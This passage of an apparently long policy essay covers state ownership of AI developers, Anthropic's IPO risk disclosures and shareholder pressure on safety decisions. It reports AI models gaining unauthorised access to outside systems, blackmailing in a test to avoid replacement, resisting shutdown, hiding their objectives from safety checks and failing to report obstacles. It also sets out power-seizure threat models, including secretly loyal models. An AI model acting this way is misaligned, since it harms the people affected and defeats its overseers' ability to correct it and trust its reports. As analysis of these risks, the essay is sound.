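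These limits keep Norwegian politicians from using the fund to protect jobs in their own districts. But they work partly because the companies it invests in are foreign. The Norwegian state also owns whole companies at home, and it has used those for social policy. Esade notes that the state imposed gender quotas on their boards three years before it imposed them on private firms. American AI developers are domestic companies of great military importance, so an American fund that held half of each one would have far more opportunity and reason to interfere.

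Even Norway's fund faces a conflict between ethics and returns. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which would have left it much less diversified. A public fund that depended on AI shares could find it equally hard to act against an AI developer.

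A fund like Norway's therefore eases much of the worry about political misuse, but it would do little for people who want public ownership to control dangerous AI. A hands-off owner can share out the profits, but to delay a model it would have to instruct the managers. The next government could then use the same power for a worse purpose.

### One national project

The most complete form of state ownership would merge the leading developers into one national project, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Forethought, a group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, gave its best guess in the research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that such a merger would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though the group was very uncertain.

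A single project is attractive because American developers would no longer have to race each other, and there would be fewer chances for a fatal mistake. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. The chance that at least one loses control is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single project that is equally careful.

However, the four chances are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar methods, so they may share blind spots. If so, four projects would be only a little riskier than one. A single project might also be less careful, because no rival would examine its models or try to look more responsible. Forethought adds that regulation could slow a race between separate companies. The waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 is one way to do that without a merger.

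State ownership could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If they pooled their chips, they might extend the lead to a year, and could then spend the extra six months testing a dangerous model before China caught up. But China might merge its own developers in response, which would cut the lead back to six months and leave both countries moving faster. It would also be politically hard to pause an American project created to beat China.

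Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a more dangerous response. Hendrycks is a safety researcher, and Schmidt and Wang have both run technology companies. They argue that China would not stand by while the United States built a superintelligence in a desert compound that satellites could easily see. China would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded and could suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the AI, so Chinese leaders would have a reason to stop the project either way.

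They could start with spying and then pay or threaten insiders to tamper with the training. If that failed, they could use computer viruses to attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They doubt that a government could escape it by building the data centres underground, which would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The cost looks like less of an obstacle now that Anthropic alone has committed about $900 billion to computing, but the delay would still be a serious problem.

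Their argument depends more on what a project can do than on who owns it. China would have much the same reason to sabotage a private American company that was close to superintelligence, so keeping the developers private would not remove the danger. But a state project would probably alarm China sooner, because its purpose would be national advantage and the armed forces would be among its first users.

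The arguments about security against theft are also closely balanced. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world. Forethought points out that the government could instead protect several companies, or make them meet strict standards.

Forethought's strongest argument is that a national project could, in the worst case, let a small group use the AI to take power and keep it. Today a developer has to sell its best models or lose customers to a competitor, but a national project could keep them for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice a problem, such as a model trained to be secretly loyal to one person. The project's leaders would also be closer to the president than the head of any one of several companies would be.

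This danger might be smaller if a central project trained and tested the basic model, and private companies then adapted it and competed to sell it. But the project would share its models only because the rules required it, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive. Once the project's leaders were powerful enough, they could change or ignore the rules.

A later essay from the same organisation, Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, is more favourable to state leadership. It argues that if the first AGI project might end up governing the world, that is a reason to prefer a government-led project to a private one. It proposes that a coalition of democratic countries run the project under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and guarantees that they would keep their sovereignty. The essay does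 not endorse an American national project, since a single government would still have nobody to overrule it. Several governments could restrain each other, but they would first have to agree on how to divide the votes, and they might be very reluctant to share the project.

### Power in private hands

Supporters of public ownership reply, with good reason, that private ownership concentrates power too. American voters can remove a president after four years, but not the co-founders who control most shareholder votes at Anthropic. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to oversee public laboratories more rigorously than venture investors have overseen private ones.

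The Constitution also helps their case. The First Amendment restrains the government and generally leaves private companies free to control their products' content. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the passenger railway Amtrak counted as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, even though Congress had set it up as a company. A state-owned AI developer might therefore have less freedom to silence its critics than a private one. But the government may also express its views, and a court could decide that a public model's answers were government speech.

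The history of the AEC suggests that congressional oversight is real but unreliable. The congressional committee on atomic energy fought the AEC over the Michigan permit, but it had also been pressing the AEC to develop nuclear power faster. A Congress afraid of China could likewise alternate between demanding safety and demanding speed from a public AI laboratory.

Opponents can reply that several private owners are safer than one public owner. When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, Anthropic could refuse and go to court. If the state had owned Anthropic, it probably would have done neither. The government already has an army, a police force and the power to tax, and giving it the best AI as well would remove one of the few institutions strong enough to refuse its demands.

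This reply assumes that several private owners will remain. Forethought estimates that two developers can share a market if total revenue is more than double the cost of training a leading model, because each can then cover its own costs with half the revenue. If training costs rise faster than revenue, the market might support only one developer. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one, and the opponents' best argument would be much weaker.

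Both sides' worries about power are good reasons to prefer a public laboratory that competes with private ones over a state takeover. A public laboratory would add another independent group able to build and examine advanced models, whereas nationalising every leading developer would leave only one. The government might still favour its own laboratory through contracts or rules, so a separate regulator would be just as necessary.

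Past cases don't show how dangerous a full state takeover of an AI developer would be, because state-owned companies have rarely made anything that could keep a government in power. A government that ran an airline badly lost money and perhaps votes, and its successor could sell the airline. Nobody knows whether voters could still replace a government that owned the most capable AI.

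## What investors are told about AI risk

Outsiders can restrain a private AI developer only if they know how dangerous its models are. A stock market listing should help inform them, because a company has to describe its risks before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 contains warnings that almost no other company has published, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But American securities law is meant to protect people who buy shares, so it requires companies to disclose dangers to everyone else only where those dangers could also cost shareholders money.

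### The duty to warn

The SEC's main rule on risk factors is Item 105 of Regulation S-K. The text, as reprinted in the National Law Review, requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make its shares "speculative or risky", each under its own heading, and to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares. Risks that almost any company faces, such as a recession, go at the end. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front, according to FindLaw.

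The SEC adopted this version in 2020, partly because it wanted fewer generic warnings and shorter lists. Lists are still long, mainly because companies can be sued for leaving something out. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a registration statement that contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact the company had to disclose. Buyers don't need to prove intent to deceive. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with proper care.

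Suppose Anthropic had known about a serious flaw in its models and left it out of the filing, and the shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $63 when the news emerged. Buyers could claim up to $20 a share, or about $22.5 billion across the 1,127 million shares in the offering, including the underwriters' extra ones. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else, such as a fall in the whole market, caused part of the loss. Someone who paid $111.50 a share on the first morning could still claim only $20, because the law measures losses from the offering price.

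Adding a warning takes only a paragraph. If the risk materializes, the company's lawyers can point to the warning, and courts are more forgiving of a wrong forecast when it came with specific warnings. Congress gave listed companies further protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded IPOs, so warnings are especially valuable in an IPO filing (Form S-1). A lawyer who is unsure whether to include a risk will therefore usually include it.

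A risk warning doesn't protect a company from investors' claims if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim on these grounds against Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet had said in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had already found a flaw in its Google+ social network that exposed users' data.

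The Alphabet case concerned a duty that continues after a company lists. The company must disclose risk factors in its annual report and any material changes in its next quarterly report, as Lexis Practice Advisor explains. It must also report certain events separately within four business days. The SEC added material cyberattacks on the company itself to that list of events in 2023, but the list does not include a model deceiving its testers. Investors also have a harder time winning lawsuits over these later reports, because they generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

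### What counts as material

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court has also described this test as whether the missing fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information, which repeating common knowledge doesn't do.

The court has refused to turn this into a numerical test. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (2011) describes a case the court heard that year against Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy that some users blamed for the loss of their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that it could ignore the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant, but the court disagreed. The ruling matters for AI because the most worrying incidents are often one-offs. If a model breaks into a stranger's computer once, nobody can calculate a failure rate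 from that, but investors may still want to know about it.

Courts decide whether a possible event is material to investors by considering both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. The Supreme Court approved this approach in 1988 in a case about Basic, a company that had denied being in merger talks. A legal commentary on the case, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, points out that the court didn't specify what combination of probability and size makes an event material. Juries also have to estimate how likely an event looked before it happened, which is hard to do fairly once they know that it did.

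If Anthropic had a 1% chance of losing its whole $1.5 trillion value in an AI disaster, the expected loss to shareholders would be $15 billion, or 83 cents a share. An expected loss of $15 billion is nearly as much as the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a court would very likely call the risk material even though the disaster is improbable.

The same sum looks different when it includes other people. Each row below describes an event with a 1% chance of happening.

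| Event | Expected harm to others | Expected loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion of damage, and the company collapses | $50bn | $15bn |
| $5 trillion of damage, and the company pays $20 billion of it | $50bn | $0.2bn |
| $100 billion of damage that nobody traces to the company | $1bn | Nothing |

Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so the first disaster costs other people more than three times as much as it costs them. In the second, the expected loss is about one cent a share, which a company could reasonably argue is too small to mention. If harm never leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales for the company, investors may have no financial reason to ask about it.

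Human extinction fits the test worst of all. Shareholders would lose everything, but so would people who had bought government bonds instead. One small investor's purchase doesn't change the odds, so extinction gives that investor no financial reason to prefer the bonds. In September The State of AI, a little-known website, wrote that a warning about extinction was either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error. It predicted that Anthropic would recast extinction as the ordinary business risks of regulation, reputation and liability.

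### What Anthropic wrote

Anthropic did some of that translating, but its filing also used the alarming words. The Axios article *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours.

Length is a poor measure of candour, however. Axios counted 50,400 words in the filing of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology few people see as a threat to human survival. Specific detail is a better measure, and Anthropic gave investors some about its own models in several places.

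The most concrete disclosure is that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges. It then collected more passwords and keys, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. The company also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

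Anthropic is less sure than it used to be that it can detect such behaviour. Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and it says its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nolan also found an admission that there is worry about existential risk inside the company.

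The problem grows as Anthropic uses its models to build their successors. Its current models already write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect it. According to passages that Carpenter (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, flaws could also pass from one generation to the next and compound. Anthropic adds that it may not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred".

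These warnings matter more because Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. The company's growth therefore relies on handing research to systems that it admits it may become less able to check. It also admits that its models' abilities could advance faster than its safety measures.

Anthropic also warns investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the largest possible losses from a disaster. One accident could therefore ruin the company, and whatever it could not pay would fall on the victims, or on a government that chose to compensate them.

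Anthropic also gives political risks unusual attention in its IPO filing. It warns that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) cites Axios' reading that the warning is about President Trump, whom the filing does not name there, and that Anthropic has no plans to change its behaviour. Companies that sell to governments often warn that new rules could hurt them, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic also fears that a quarrel with officials could frighten away private customers, a risk it could hardly call remote after the Pentagon dispute.

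### What SpaceX wrote about xAI

SpaceX's filing covered xAI under the same rules. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's filing, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

SpaceX's warnings to investors about xAI included the "heightened risks" of the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode in xAI's chatbot, Grok. SpaceX said these modes might produce misinformation, explicit material or sexual images of people who had not consented, which could lead to lawsuits and investigations. This is a good risk factor in the legal sense because it names a product, a harm and how that harm could cost the company money.

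Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in an IPO filing, which implies that SpaceX did not go as far. Yet Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has said for years that AI could destroy humanity. The two companies develop similar technology and are both led by people who fear it, but they described the danger to investors very differently, so Item 105 evidently leaves companies a lot of choice about how much to say.

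Anthropic also has a commercial reason to say more about risk. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point, since it courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. Public warnings may reassure a bank choosing an AI supplier, but they fit less well with the appeal of a product that has an "Unhinged" mode.

### Whether the filing plays down the danger

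Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's S-1 in detail, thinks it is still not frank enough. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety.

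The document's purpose partly answers the complaint about danger, because Item 105 requires Anthropic to explain how each risk affects the company. When a sentence about catastrophe ends with possible damage to "our business", the company is following that rule, even if the result sounds absurd. Anthropic also names its own models when it describes actual incidents, but it attributes the largest danger to advanced AI systems in general.

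Companies don't have to state the probability of a risk factor, though the rule doesn't stop them from doing so. A reader who learns that something "could" happen can't tell whether the managers have in mind one chance in a million or one in ten. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A 10% chance of losing a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $150 billion. Nobody can calculate the true probability, and lawyers have good reason to keep a guess out of a document that people can sue over. Still, investors can learn more about what the company's leader believes from Amodei's estimate than from several pages of risks that "could" or "may" occur.

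The document's legal purpose supports Mowshowitz on the question of willingness to give up profit for safety. Investors would certainly want to know if Anthropic's managers were prepared to halt a profitable model for a year, so understating that willingness would fail the standards of securities law as well as those of the safety movement.

Anthropic's defence is that it told investors that its directors must also consider the public benefit and that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. If that is its real policy, it has not understated anything. Mowshowitz's criticism assumes that the company would do more than it admits, and he could be proved right only if the company made an expensive decision.

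The warnings did not put buyers off, and Anthropic raised its price after publishing them. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) remarks that investors can buy a share of the potential gains, but nobody can pay to escape the potential harm. Investors did not necessarily ignore the risk factors. Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years, so most buyers had probably allowed for them already. In legal terms, the filing did little to alter the "total mix" of information available to investors.

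### What safety laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals directly with dangers to the public and applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Securities rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that sell shares to the public | Developers of the largest models, listed or not; the fullest duties apply above $500m of yearly revenue |
| Which dangers | Any that a reasonable investor would think important | Mainly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1bn of damage |
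| When | Before the offering, then every quarter and year | With each new model, and within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident |
| Who can read it | Everyone | Everyone, except that incident reports go to state officials |
| Penalty | Investors' losses, possibly billions of dollars | Up to $1m per violation |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing such documents voluntarily.

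Model reports usually contain far more about a model's behaviour than an S-1 does. The report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes a blackmail test. The model played an office assistant and learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. A researcher can criticise that set-up or repeat it with another model, but can't do either from the S-1's phrase about behaviour resembling blackmail.

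Securities rules can still make public some incidents that SB 53 would not. The California law mostly treats an incident as critical if someone is hurt, or if a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The unauthorised access by Anthropic's models, as Mills describes it, probably doesn't qualify. California also keeps incident reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. Investors could therefore learn from a listed developer's quarterly report about an accident that never appears in the state's public records.

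Listing also raises the amount of money at stake when a developer breaks a promise. Suppose a listed company worth $1.5 trillion states in its safety framework that it tests every model before its own staff use it. It skips a test, the model damages a customer's systems, and the shares fall by 10%. The penalty under SB 53 might be $1 million, but shareholders have lost $150 billion, and those who bought after the false statement can sue for some of that loss. The threat of such a lawsuit gives managers a strong reason to keep the company's promises.

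The risk of investor lawsuits also gives listed developers a reason to promise less. Courts often dismiss claims over statements too vague for an investor to rely on, so "we take testing seriously" is legally safer than "we test every model for two weeks". A listed developer's lawyers may therefore push for vaguer wording in its safety framework. SB 53 only partly prevents this, because developers write their own frameworks and decide how specific to be.

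Neither kind of law covers slower and more scattered harms well. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, compared Anthropic's S-1 with a register of 103 AI risks that he keeps with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. He wants Anthropic to also file a "Public Risk Statement" explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

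Delaware law offers a possible starting point. It requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served "those materially affected by the corporation’s conduct". Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

Some of his examples show how difficult the second document would be to write. They include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that flagged innocent people, and Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI's models. Anthropic caused neither, so it would have no reason to list them, and one company can't see the combined effect of a whole industry. A regulator could see that effect if it collected the same facts from every developer. It could also collect them from OpenAI without waiting for the company to sell shares.

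## Whether shareholders weaken decisions about safety

Critics of stock market listings worry more about what shareholders want than about what they know. They argue that owners who want growth will push a developer to release models before they are safe. Shareholders can apply this pressure by voting, suing or selling their shares. Selling lowers the share price, which makes staff who own shares poorer and makes it harder for the company to raise money again. Competition from rival developers also pushes a company to hurry, and would do so even if it had no shareholders.

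At Anthropic, public shareholders' votes have very little effect, and a lawsuit against the board for being cautious would probably fail. The share price matters more, because the people who run the company own a lot of the shares. But the clearest examples of developers loosening their safety rules involve competition, and they happened while Anthropic and OpenAI were both private.

### Who votes at Anthropic

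The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board and shareholders fill the other three, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In late October the trust had one vacancy and four members: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

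The seven co-founders decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Their joint "Class F" share carries 50.1% of the votes, and issuing more stock cannot reduce that percentage. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which together can never have more than 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. But if a majority of the co-founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide the outcome.

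The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. They keep control even if they give away their other shares. If the founders' control ended, Class A shareholders could elect the three directors, but not all at once, because the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The trust would keep its four seats because its own special share has no expiry date.

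Insiders could still change the trust. When Anthropic described it in 2023, it mentioned a "failsafe" that let large supermajorities of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders get a special class of stock for this kind of vote, which pays nothing and is limited to certain matters. The public could not overrule the trust without the founders, who, like the employees, have much of their own wealth in Anthropic shares.

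The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. In early October one of its four board seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie under the rules at that time.

Protecting founders from shareholders makes a company safer only if the founders care more about safety than the shareholders do. At Meta, it has probably had the opposite effect. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Jerusalem Post reported.

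### What shareholders can sue over

In July 2026, a Delaware court held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests. Gadinis (2026) applies this ruling to Anthropic.

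A company's legal form matters less than it might seem when its board delays a model. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and directors of an ordinary company could say that a dangerous product might ruin it. Legal form matters more when safety and shareholders' interests conflict even in the long run. This might happen in a takeover, where a public benefit corporation has more room to refuse an offer. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) includes Gadinis's example of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders.

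Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if they think the directors have failed to balance these interests. In a listed company, those suing must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price in early December, $2 million bought about 16,500 Anthropic shares, so many investors could bring a case.

Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder. The directors have done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not reach a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. A board that read the test results, took advice and recorded its reasons would almost certainly win.

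The same rule protects a board that releases a model too early. A shareholder who cares about safety could sue the directors for ignoring the public, but would face the same test. People who own no shares cannot sue under this law, even if the model harms them. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence or defective products.

It is harder for investors to enforce the trust's own rules. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep them until the case ends. If two-thirds of Anthropic's shares carry votes, that holding would be worth nearly $150 billion. In practice, enforcement therefore depends on the trustees, the company and the founders, who can also enforce the agreement.

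### A six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic has a profitable new model ready, but tests show that it deceives users, and the trust's four directors outvote the other three to delay it for six months. If this set back the whole company's sales growth by six months, the shares would be worth about 17% less to an investor who expects sales to grow by 45% a year, a loss of about $370 billion at early December's valuation.

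| Who might object | What they could do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Vote against directors, or sell | They lose any vote the founders oppose, but selling lowers the price |
| A holder of $2 million of shares | Sue the directors for failing to balance interests | Fails if the board was careful |
| People who bought just before the news | Sue over misleading forecasts | May win money, but cannot force a release |
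| Amazon and Google | Hold back staged funding, or give scarce chips to others | Could hurt within months, though their shares mostly carry no votes |
| Employees | Leave, or vote with the founders to change the trust | Powerful if many act together |
| Co-founders | Replace three directors, or overrule the trust with employees' help | The best chance of reversing the decision |

The people most able to reverse the delay already work at Anthropic. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $29 billion at $121 a share, and would lose about $5 billion on paper from the delay. Each has promised to give away 80% of their equity, so the personal loss would be about $1 billion out of nearly $6 billion, which probably wouldn't change how any of them lives. An employee with $3 million of shares would have more reason to be angry, because they would lose about $500,000, which might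 be their house deposit.

Employees may still support the delay, since many joined Anthropic for its views on safety. The company also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

A delay would be harder to get if Amodei opposed it. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the release plan based on it are good enough. According to Sharma, their decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. The trust cannot give orders about daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It could appoint directors willing to overrule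 or dismiss Amodei, but by then customers might already be using the model.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier said he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic's structure therefore protects a cautious board from shareholders better than it protects the public from an incautious chief executive. Sharma proposes that boards write down who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and that they calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Calculating the cost in advance is especially useful, because a board that first learns it during a crisis has a reason to look for weaknesses in the safety team's evidence.

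### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic. It appoints and can remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to these terms in a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, when it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation.

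| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Can stop a release directly | No, though it must approve some risk reports | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Stake in the company | None | 26% |
| Who normally decides on a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |

The foundation also has more reason to want OpenAI to make money. Stokel-Walker puts the foundation's stake at 26%, which would be worth about $325 billion at the valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round. If a delay lowered that valuation by 10%, the foundation would have over $30 billion less for its charitable work. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, thinks "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

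OpenAI has tried to keep some distance between the foundation's board and the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Outsiders still can't easily tell whether the committee would overrule Sam Altman, because the foundation doesn't have to publish much about how it works.

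OpenAI's history is the best reason to doubt how much formal powers matter. In November 2023 its board had every right to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors forced it to take him back within days, without a shareholder vote. Many employees were hoping to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal in doubt. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety. The episode therefore shows that employees can defeat a board, but not that investors defeated a safety decision.

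Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found only three companies that gave somebody the power to put a mission ahead of investors, Fortune (2026) reported: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. The board later opposed selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, and in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business over the board's objections. Three companies are too few to show how often such boards fail, but the boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's both lost to people who controlled the money or the staff.

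### What a share price does to managers

The best-known study of how listing changes research is Bernstein (2015), *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* It covers only American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, of which 1,488 went ahead and 323 withdrew. Comparing listed companies with private ones more generally would be misleading, since stronger companies may be more likely to list. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq falls in the two months after they file. Such a fall has little to do with the quality of one company's research, so Bernstein used it to separate the effect of listing from that of company quality.

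Over the next five years, other inventors cited the listed companies' patents about 40% less than they would have if the companies had stayed private. The number of patents changed little. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed produced less original work, and the companies bought more inventions from outside. The drop in citations was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had a more secure job. If the same is true of AI developers, Anthropic's founders may be right to want protection from shareholders.

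The study is only loosely relevant to AI safety, however. Bernstein measured the originality of companies' patents and did not examine how carefully the companies tested their products. Most of the companies were also tiny compared with Anthropic, and none had a trust with power over its board. If Anthropic's research did become less original, that could slow both the development of dangerous models and the search for ways to control them.

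*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at American workplaces with their owners' profits. When a company met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts, its injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher than when it missed them or beat them comfortably. In the periods with higher injury rates, staff had heavier workloads and companies cut spending that managers could easily reduce. Busy years alone probably don't explain the difference, because companies that beat forecasts comfortably were presumably busy too.

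A developer about to miss a forecast could save time in a similar way, for example by testing a new model for two weeks instead of four. But a missed forecast can usually do more harm to a manager whose job depends on shareholders than to Anthropic's founders. Anthropic's staff are less protected than its founders, and if one delay cost them money, some would oppose the next. The need to raise money in future adds less pressure for now, because Anthropic has enough cash to wait out a low share price.

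Investors may also tolerate founders who ignore them. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Shares in companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with equal votes trailed slightly. Strong companies are better able to demand unequal votes, so the votes may not have caused the difference. But the figures give Anthropic's shareholders little reason to think that powerful founders hurt returns.

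### What the developers have done under pressure

In September 2026, while OpenAI was private and seeking $30 billion, it gave up revenue for safety by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *The Wall Street Journal* had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

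Needing money therefore didn't stop OpenAI from holding back a model. But the delay was short, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, although in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI also decided to hold back the model during weeks of public alarm about AI, when releasing a deceptive model could have driven away customers and led to new laws. A six-month delay in a calmer year would be stronger evidence that needing money doesn't weaken the company's decisions about safety.

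Anthropic made a similar choice in the spring of 2026, before it listed. It held back its most capable model, Mythos, from general release until it had better safeguards. The founders wrote in a letter to investors that this meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis treats the decision as a good example of a company applying its own rules. The decision also suited Anthropic's business, which depends on banks, insurers and drug companies trusting its products.

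Anthropic has not announced a comparable decision since listing, but by 5 December its shares had traded for only about two weeks. It released its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, nine days before it priced its shares. The public got Fable, the version with strong safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Mythos. Restricting Mythos so soon before selling shares counts a little against the idea that investors make developers careless, although restricting a product is much cheaper than delaying it.

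### Pressure from rivals

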